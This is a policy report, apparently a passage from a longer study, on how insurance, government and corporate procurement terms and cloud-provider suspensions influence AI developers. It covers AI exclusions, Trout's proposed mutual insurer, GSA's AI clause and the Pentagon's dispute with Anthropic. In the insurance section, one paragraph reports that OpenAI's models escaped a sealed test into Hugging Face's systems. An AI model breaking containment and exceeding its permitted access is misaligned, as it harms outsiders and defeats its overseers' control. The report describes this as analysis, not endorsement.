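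A company's customers can also overestimate its insurance cover. Many owners of building projects still assume that a contractor's standard policy covers injury and damage broadly, according to Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*. A contractor can meet an owner's insurance requirement by showing the right certificate, yet have no cover for an error in an AI-assisted drawing.

CSIS suggests that regulators set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each type of policy, whether it covers AI. Lloyd's of London did this for cyber risk in July 2019, when it directed its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. The requirement began to apply in January 2020. A similar order for AI could remove much of the uncertainty about whether policies cover AI within a year or two, and some policyholders would learn that they had no cover.

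Even a company that knows about an exclusion gets little guidance from it. In principle, a business that must pay for its own AI errors has more reason to prevent them. But CG 40 47 applies equally whether a company checks every AI output or none, so the insurer doesn't reward the checks. The surest way to keep the cover is to stop using generative AI in any work that could lead to a claim. Even that might not be enough under Berkley's wording, because an allegation of AI use can trigger the exclusion.

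Insurers could give companies a better incentive to use AI safely by making exceptions to their AI exclusions. According to Big "I", Insuraviews expects some insurers to restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an outsider can audit. That would turn the exclusion into a condition of cover, much like insurers' demand for multi-factor authentication. Jones Day already advises policyholders to negotiate exceptions for incidental AI use, but those depend on how little AI a company uses and don't require it to use AI safely.

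### Cover that comes with conditions

A smaller group of insurers sells policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered one called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for an AI system, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system performs worse. Munich Re therefore has a reason to examine a system before insuring it, as it did with an AI tool that screens mortgages.

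Beazley, an insurer in the Lloyd's market, asks structured questions about how a customer governs its AI and makes the answers a condition of cover. Questionnaires were the weak point of cyber insurance because companies answered them optimistically, and companies can do the same with questions about AI. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. Explicit wording makes clear what is covered, but it doesn't by itself require safer practice. Other British insurers took similar steps in the autumn, while American insurers remained focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

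Armilla sells policies backed by Lloyd's insurers that cover AI errors, underperformance and breaches of regulation, with limits of up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, covers up to $50 million. It sells only to companies certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Outside evaluators check compliance every quarter, so they can find a lapse within three months, while a cyber insurer that relies on an annual form might not find one for a year.

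AIUC-1 is the closest thing in AI to the cyber insurers' demand for multi-factor authentication, but few companies have to meet it. Those that volunteer are often young suppliers that need to reassure large customers, and Trout attributes the boom in AI insurance start-ups to that need. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named AIUC policyholder only in February 2026. It is too early to tell from insurance claims whether certified companies cause less harm.

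Many businesses can't replace the cover that the exclusions remove. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes reported that there is no "admitted" replacement for generative AI cover, meaning one sold by a state-licensed insurer under the state's rules for rates and forms. AXA XL has offered an AI extension to its cyber policies since October 2024, but only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. Using ChatGPT doesn't qualify a business, though that is how most businesses use AI.

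Insurers also have no AI equivalent of multi-factor authentication that they can require. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found 329, or 92%, in which no standard cyber control would have helped, according to Hinton. Login checks and software patches keep out intruders, but they can't show that an authorised AI system has given a correct answer or stayed within its authority. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI controls, so it gains if insurers accept this finding, but the reasoning is sound.

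The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber. CFC and AIUC have started selling cover without government help. CSIS replies that an AI market that grew as slowly as the cyber market would not mature until the mid-2040s. Both views could be right about deployers, since cover can become easy to buy long before insurers learn which conditions to attach.

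### What reaches the frontier developers

Frontier developers buy little of this insurance relative to what they could owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon. That is 1.5% of Trout's $20 billion ceiling for commercial insurance. Anthropic is using its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported limit. It has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. An insurer that pays none of a settlement has no financial reason to inspect how a developer gathers its training data.

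Insurers hold back from covering AI because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. They normally rely on claims being mostly independent, so that premiums from the many customers without a loss pay for the losses of the few. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

A developer that can't buy enough cover can set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this, and Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. A captive may lower a company's costs, but it doesn't add an outside insurer that can refuse cover until the company makes changes.

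Pressure from insured deployers is also weak, because developers' contracts leave most losses with the customer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers use comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover customers' losses. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year could recover at most that amount towards a $5 million injury claim, so if it loses its AI cover, it can't pass much of the risk back to the developer. It also has little power to demand better terms, because it has only a few frontier developers to choose from.

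In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm was to an outsider, as Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that could have set terms in advance. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for shared defences, but OpenAI had not agreed to this when CSIS published its account. Verisk had confirmed on 10 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Those exclusions would leave more risk with the businesses that use agents and would not make a developer's tests more secure.

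### Trout's mutual insurer and narrow mandate

Trout asks when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, and answers in two steps. The first is to look for cases where companies' incentives to take care are already too weak. If a company bore the full cost of its accidents and judged the risks correctly, insurance could only make it less careful.

Trout finds several distortions among frontier developers. The developers are racing for a market where the winner may take most of the revenue. Safety research helps rivals that didn't pay for it, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the company responsible and leave its victims unpaid. Young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare but severe risks. Insurance can help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies for faulty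 products.

The second step is to ask whether an insurer would use that opening, which depends on the policyholder, the type of risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the market. Trout concludes that the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. The members would share the cost of one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to watch the others. No single member would control the board.

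Trout doesn't expect this to happen by default and proposes a narrow law that would require developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a captive insurer that covers only its parent company. In a January 2026 summary, Trout recommends trying a voluntary mutual insurer first, with the mandate as a fallback. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, which would probably gain from more demand for AI insurance, but did the research before joining and without AIUC's funding.

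Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers can't price AI risk finely enough to reward safety. Companies needn't report most AI incidents, and few insurers employ people who could assess a complex AI system. Insurers would therefore base premiums on a company's revenue or industry, as they did for cyber insurance. Trout accepts that prices may be crude but replies that premiums would still rise as a company deployed more AI, which would discourage reckless growth.

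Suppose five developers of equal size each have expected losses of $40 million a year and pay the same amount in premiums. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year would halve the expected losses of any developer that installs it.

| Situation | Premium | Cost of safeguard | Total for a developer that installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody installs the safeguard | $40m | None | Not applicable |
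| One developer installs it and the insurer prices each company separately | $20m | $10m | $30m |
| One developer installs it and the insurer charges all five the same | $36m | $10m | $46m |
| The insurer requires all five to install it | $20m | $10m | $30m |

With equal premiums, a developer that adopts the safeguard alone spends $10 million to save $4 million, so it has no reason to do so. Schwarcz and Wolff are right about that case. Charging by activity would not help, because it rewards a developer for doing less rather than for doing the same work more safely. But all five developers are better off if the insurer makes the safeguard a condition of cover, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. A mutual could therefore work with crude prices if it set good conditions.

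An insurer would still have to know which safeguard to require. The more serious part of Schwarcz and Wolff's objection is that there is little agreement on how to make AI systems safer, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Trout answers that insurers can test AI systems cheaply by attacking them in controlled conditions. He also points to nuclear power, where insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation. That was the right order of magnitude, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

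The nuclear comparison supports Trout on the size of premiums more than on the choice of safeguards. A reactor runs for decades, while frontier developers replace their models several times a year, so a test result or safety rule can soon become outdated. Insurers may also be unable to run the tests. A June 2026 analysis by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, found that they could not properly evaluate frontier models when developers restricted access, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model. A mutual could make access a condition of membership, but its members would write their own rules. Although no single developer could control the board, all of them might prefer lenient rules.

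Liability law could undermine a mutual as well. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that AI insurers may protect customers from lawsuits instead of reducing risk, as cyber insurers' lawyers sometimes did by keeping evidence out of the record. Trout shares this concern and favours no-fault liability for catastrophes. A developer would then pay even if nobody could prove negligence, so the insurer would save much less by hiding evidence of carelessness.

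The sums would be far larger than under today's policies. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic outlines a first layer of about $500 million in private cover and, above that, an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Rival developers could in theory set up such a pool themselves, but the free-riding that Trout describes gives each of them a reason to let the others pay. A mandate would solve that problem, but a legislature would have to pass it before any insurer could write the first policy under it.

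## Procurement terms: what large buyers can require and how soon

Frontier developers can operate with little insurance, but they need customers. A large buyer can set conditions on how a supplier handles data, which components it uses and what tests it runs. It can also require the supplier to carry certain insurance, as building owners do with their contractors.

### How a clause spreads

A buyer usually starts by adding the new clause to its standard terms, which apply to every contract it signs from then on. Older contracts keep their original wording until they are renewed or both sides agree to an amendment. If renewal dates are spread evenly, the average wait for renewal is half the contract's length, or 30 months for five-year contracts. US agencies often buy services for one year with options for four more, and an agency that adds the clause whenever it takes up an option cuts the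 average wait to six months.

Suppliers may then have to put the clause into their own subcontracts, a practice procurement lawyers call flow-down. An AI developer is often several contracts away from the final buyer. Suppose an agency hires a software company, which rents a model from a cloud provider, which licenses it from the developer. If each contract lasts a year, renews independently of the others and changes only at renewal, the clause reaches the software company after six months on average, the cloud provider after 12 and the developer after 18. If the clause doesn't require flow-down, it may never reach the developer.

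Buyers can avoid much of this wait by amending existing contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for the rest of the US government, runs a catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule. Contracts under it can last 20 years, so GSA periodically sends every supplier the same amendment, known as a mass modification.

### Why government buying is slower

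A company can change its purchasing terms as soon as its managers and lawyers agree. A US agency making a significant change must normally publish it, take comments for at least 30 days and wait at least 60 days from publication before the change takes effect. Most of the delay comes from answering the comments, estimating costs and clearing the text with the White House. The Defense Department, GSA and NASA also have to agree on any change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases.

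A losing bidder can also protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide, and the agency usually has to put the contract on hold in the meantime. A protest can therefore delay the first contracts that contain a new clause, though it doesn't stop the clause itself from taking effect.

Officials can skip some of these steps. An interim rule takes effect before the agency has considered comments. A deviation lets an agency depart from the standard regulation without amending it. The Pentagon can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most procurement rules, as it did with Anthropic in 2025. Congress can speed up the process by setting a deadline in a statute.

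### Huawei equipment, contractor security and software

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 shows the effect of a fixed date. From 13 August 2019, it barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and some equipment from three other Chinese manufacturers. A year later, it also barred agencies from contracting with any company that used the equipment, even in work unrelated to the government.

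Officials met both dates only by issuing interim rules. They published the rule on contractors' own use of the equipment on 14 July 2020, so companies had two years' notice of the ban but only 30 days' notice of its detailed terms. Contractors had to make a "reasonable inquiry", which did not have to include an audit, and then state whether they used the equipment. The ban on supplying the equipment also applied to subcontractors, but the ban on using it applied only to the company that held the government contract.

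The 24 months from signature to the second ban do not include the long time it took to decide on the ban. The House Intelligence Committee warned against Huawei and ZTE in October 2012, almost eight years before the second ban took effect.

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took much longer to get from announcement to contracts. Defence contractors that handled sensitive information had to follow a federal security standard by the end of 2017, but the Pentagon largely relied on their own assurances that they did. In July 2019, its inspector general reported that contractors weren't applying the standard consistently. Officials announced CMMC that year to replace contractors' unchecked assurances with certification.

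The Pentagon issued an interim rule for CMMC, its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, in September 2020, then redesigned the programme in November 2021 after contractors complained about its cost and complexity. It needed one regulation to define the programme, which took effect in December 2024, and another to put it into contracts, which followed on 10 November 2025. CMMC was designed to end compliance that existed only on paper, but its first phase, which began more than six years after the programme was announced, mostly required contractors to assess themselves. The rule scheduled wider use of outside assessors for November 2026 and full application for November 2028.

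The secure-software attestation came sooner but didn't last. In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had reached US agencies through a SolarWinds software update. President Biden responded with an executive order in May 2021, and in September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies to collect signed statements from software suppliers about their development practices. The government didn't finish the standard form until March 2024. Agencies had to collect it for critical software by June 2024 and for other software by September.

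A supplier could sign the attestation form without an outside assessment. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to move towards requiring evidence as well, but Trump removed that requirement in June. OMB withdrew the government-wide attestation mandate in January 2026 and let each agency choose its own checks. The mandate for critical software had taken 37 months to put in place and was in force for about 19 months.

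### Walmart's radio tags

Private buyers can set requirements without going through rulemaking, but they can't always shorten the time suppliers need to meet them. In June 2003 Walmart, the world's largest retailer, told its top 100 suppliers to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags on cases and pallets by January 2005. Walmart hoped to track stock more accurately than with barcodes, because a scanner can detect RFID tags without a clear view of them.

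When the deadline came, Walmart's radio-tagging programme covered only a few distribution centres in Texas, and many suppliers tagged only some of their goods. Each tag cost far more than the few cents that would have made tagging every case worthwhile, and suppliers paid for the tags even though Walmart expected to receive most of the savings. Radio signals also worked poorly around metal and liquids, which was a serious problem for suppliers of products such as canned soup and shampoo.

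Many suppliers stuck tags on cases just before shipping and changed nothing in their own warehouses, a practice the industry called "slap and ship". This met Walmart's demand but gave the suppliers little use of the data. Walmart's threat was also weak, because it could hardly stop selling the leading brands of detergent and nappies. It moved on to clothing, where individual tags were more useful. In 2022, after the technology had become cheap and reliable, it extended its requirement to other goods such as toys and electronics.

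| Purchase condition | Adopted or announced | First binding date | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, agency purchases | August 2018 | August 2019 | 12 |
| Walmart's RFID tags | June 2003 | January 2005 | 19 |
| Section 889, contractors' own use | August 2018 | August 2020 | 24 |
| Attestation for critical software | May 2021 | June 2024 | 37 |
| CMMC | Mid-2019 | November 2025 | About 77 |

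The quickest of these conditions was Section 889, for which Congress set a date that officials could not move. It was also easier to meet, because a company can check for a named brand of equipment more easily than it can prove that it writes secure software. Walmart announced its demand quickly, but compliance by the deadline was only partial.

### What corporate buyers ask of AI vendors

Corporate customers helped change OpenAI's training policy within months. In February 2023 several large banks restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT, and businesses worried that a developer might train its models on their confidential data. On 1 March, three months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI stopped training on data that customers sent through its API unless they opted in. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that customers clearly wanted this. OpenAI made the same promise for ChatGPT Enterprise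 when it launched the product in August.

That is about as fast as private pressure has changed what a frontier developer does. The request was easy to meet, because OpenAI had other sources of training data and could charge businesses for privacy. The promise didn't cover everyone who used the consumer version, and customers can't easily check what a developer does with their data.

Buyers have since added AI to the questionnaires they send suppliers. FS-ISAC, a security group for financial firms, published a guide to assessing generative AI vendors in 2024, and the questionnaire that many American universities share gained AI questions in 2025. The questions cover topics such as training data, human oversight and testing. As with cyber insurers' forms, the weakness is that the vendor supplies the answers.

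Some buyers want suppliers to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 that sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks. Microsoft has asked some suppliers of AI for sensitive uses to obtain certification. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, about 13 months after the standard was published. The certificate shows that an auditor has examined a company's management system, but it is weak evidence of how a particular model behaves.

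Most contracts are confidential, so outsiders see vendors' standard terms more often than the terms a large bank negotiates. The standard terms still favour developers on liability, which suggests that buyers have won more concessions on data than on who pays for errors.

### Federal rules for buying AI

Purchasing policies can change before suppliers have adapted to them. The Biden administration's memo on buying AI began to apply to new solicitations in March 2025, and OMB replaced it on 3 April. The new purchasing memo, M-25-22, applied to solicitations and contract extensions from about the start of October. It required agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor and to stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent.

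In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that met two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Guidance issued in December by the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies were to write the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. At a minimum, vendors had to provide documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training and limits, and give users a way to report bad outputs. A vendor could do much of this without changing its model.

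GSA tried to turn these policies into a standard clause quickly. It published a draft on 6 March and at first allowed two weeks for comments. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explained that GSA had used the catalogue's own update process instead of normal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to all existing and new Schedule contracts through the next mass modification, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). If GSA had kept to that timetable, the clause could have reached suppliers within a couple of months.

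GSA's draft clause would have required contractors to disclose the AI systems they used to perform a contract, as Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) noted. It would also have overridden the seller's own licence terms on AI, even where the government had already accepted them, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The draft itself, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI systems" as those developed and produced in the United States.

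Industry objected, and by 26 March GSA had postponed the clause to a later update and extended the comment period to 3 April (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). A second draft, issued on 17 June, dealt only with government data in large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It protected trade secrets, capped what a vendor would owe for removing a rejected system and gave vendors a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

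Vendors had until 3 August to comment on the new version of the GSA's draft AI procurement rule (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections, including to the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

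GSA then issued the clause as a deviation, ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause came out on 1 October (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*) and took effect on 19 October, with some changes that industry had requested (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The process took seven and a half months from the first draft, or about 15 months from Trump's order on unbiased AI. That is much faster than CMMC, but the comment rounds still gave suppliers time to narrow the clause. Some who had commented were relieved at the result but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

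The clause covers GSA's contracts, which are only part of what the government buys. Federal purchasing rules also still did not cover agencies' own use of AI to evaluate bids. In late October, industry and legal experts were urging the council in charge of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to set standards, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

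### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The Pentagon used its buying power to make AI developers accept fewer limits on the use of their models. Its dispute with Anthropic shows how quickly a government can act when it negotiates with a few suppliers instead of waiting for new regulation.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for that work already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

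That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

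On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that national security depended on the company. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

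At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service that day, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. These agencies could act fast because they were deployers with other models available.

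On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave military organisations 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products, and said that all current and future contracts with defence suppliers should include the ban. On 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90% complete and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

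### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the designations. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly and had unlawfully acted without first giving the company a hearing. The law behind the designation she blocked covers sabotage by an adversary, and Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic planned any. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

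Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose a boycott on contractors' unrelated business. Section 889 had covered contractors' use of Huawei equipment in unrelated work, but Congress had authorised that restriction and given contractors two years to comply. Hegseth tried to go further, with immediate effect, in a social media post.

On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, citing the risk of interfering with how the military obtained AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority called it reasonable to exclude a company that had refused to allow certain military uses.

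The outcome differed largely because the second law defines a supply chain risk more broadly. It covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the company's motives don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deliberate subversion and not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

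On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that seventeen former officials supported the request in a brief, arguing that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling bars the government-wide ban and the boycott.

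### What the developers changed

Anthropic kept its last two restrictions despite the threat of losing business. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government's decision affected private purchases as well as its own. More than 100 corporate customers had asked about the dispute, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

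The government's need for the technology weakened its bargaining position. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were already using it.

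Other developers accepted the Pentagon's main term. OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, 49 days after Hegseth's January order, and Google amended its existing contract on 27 April, 108 days after the order. xAI also has a deal for classified work, according to Reuters.

| Developer | What it agreed to | Limits it kept or added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropping most of its restrictions on military use | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
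| OpenAI | Use for "all lawful purposes" on classified systems | Control of its own safety systems, cloud-only use and contract language on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Google | Use for "any lawful government purpose" and help in changing safety settings on request | Contract language against domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |

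The clearest case of a buyer loosening safeguards is the Pentagon's deal with Google. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI kept full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage". In February, however, Google had left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

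OpenAI's customers reacted against its Defense Department deal. After the news, ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295% in a day and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's store, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* (2026). On 2 March, three days after reaching the agreement, OpenAI amended it to ban intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles clear and did not attribute the change to lost customers.

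It is hard to tell how much these limits restrict the military. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that OpenAI's limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were, because OpenAI runs the safety software itself and involves staff with security clearances. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. But OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy would not remove the limit.

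## Cloud provider policies: suspensions and changed defaults

OpenAI argued that it could enforce its limits on the Pentagon because it runs the safety software itself. Cloud providers are in an even stronger position because they host their customers' data and programs on machines they can switch off.

Cloud providers change what customers do in two ways. They can suspend a customer for breaking the terms of service, which can take only hours. They can also change a default setting for every customer, usually with months of notice, because a sudden change could lock thousands of businesses out of their own systems.

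### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. At 7:19 p.m. Pacific time on 9 January, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. the next day, according to the complaint Parler (2021) filed in federal court. That gave the company 28 hours and 40 minutes to find another host. It didn't find one in time, and the site went offline overnight.

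Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) cited the next clause, which let AWS suspend or terminate the account "immediately upon notice". Parler didn't deny that some posts broke AWS's rules, and it admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. Nearly all hosting contracts contain similar terms, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a commentary by two internet lawyers on Eric Goldman's blog.

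AWS decided to suspend Parler three days after the Capitol riot, but told the company that it had already reported 98 violent posts over several weeks. In a later filing, Parler (2021) replied that AWS had never questioned its moderation system before 8 January, and in mid-December was still trying to sell it software that would have made leaving AWS harder. On either account, AWS tolerated the posts until the riot. Eric Goldman's blog attributes the timing partly to current events and public relations. If so, cloud providers would suspend a customer quickly after a scandal but put little pressure on it beforehand.

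Parler's website, hosted by a company called DDoS-Guard, reappeared about a week later with a message from its chief executive, Lanxon and Thomson (2021) reported in *Parler reappears, but its full return could take some time*. Restoring the social network took longer. Parler's engineers had written the code for AWS's systems, and Amazon's decision had put off other suppliers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*.

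Parler returned on 15 February, 40 days after the riot, on servers run by a small Californian company, SkySilk. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* reported that the network promised to use an algorithm and human moderators to remove posts that threatened or incited violence. SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021) noted that its older posts were gone.

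Parler did change its rules, at least on paper. AWS wasn't the only pressure on it, because Apple and Google had removed Parler from their app stores in the same few days. Parler also tried to make sure nobody could suspend it again. In September 2022 it bought a cloud company and began seeking other customers at risk of losing their hosts, according to Euronews' *Social media app Parler buys cloud-services provider* (2022). That business collapsed within about a year, but Parler's next owners also run their own cloud. Parler's chief executive says nobody can now take it down as Amazon did, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Right-wing social media platform Parler buys assets from bankrupt Edgio*.

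### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

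The announcement came 50 days after the article, but about seven months after the first press reports. The Associated Press had linked Azure to Israeli surveillance in February, as SecurityWeek recounts. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

Microsoft was slow partly because it doesn't look at customers' content in this kind of investigation. It checked its own accounts, emails and contracts, and found records of the Israeli ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked *The Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't see because of its privacy promises. A cloud provider that keeps such promises will often depend on journalists or leakers to learn that a customer has broken the provider's rules.

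Unit 8200 appears to have used the delay to move the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and it planned to put them on AWS, according to Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Amazon didn't comment. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes, so even a very large customer can leave quickly if it sees a suspension coming and has somewhere to move its data.

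The suspension may still have caused problems for the Israelis. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* cites a document from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, which says that Israeli authorities have been unable to open some original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked access. The document came to light in October 2026 in an American prosecution that relies on copies of those recordings.

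Campaigners against Microsoft's work for Israel welcomed the decision but told the *Wall Street Journal* that it affected only "a small subset of services to only one unit", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Most of the contract continued. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* reported that Microsoft's final review supported the interim findings without examining the military's data. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (June 2026) reported that Microsoft then promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts. Microsoft made that promise ten months after the *Guardian* article, about six times as long as it took to suspend the services.

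### Compulsory login checks

Changed defaults are slower than suspensions, but they reach customers who have done nothing wrong. The best recent examples involve multi-factor authentication (MFA), which cyber insurers also began demanding in 2021.

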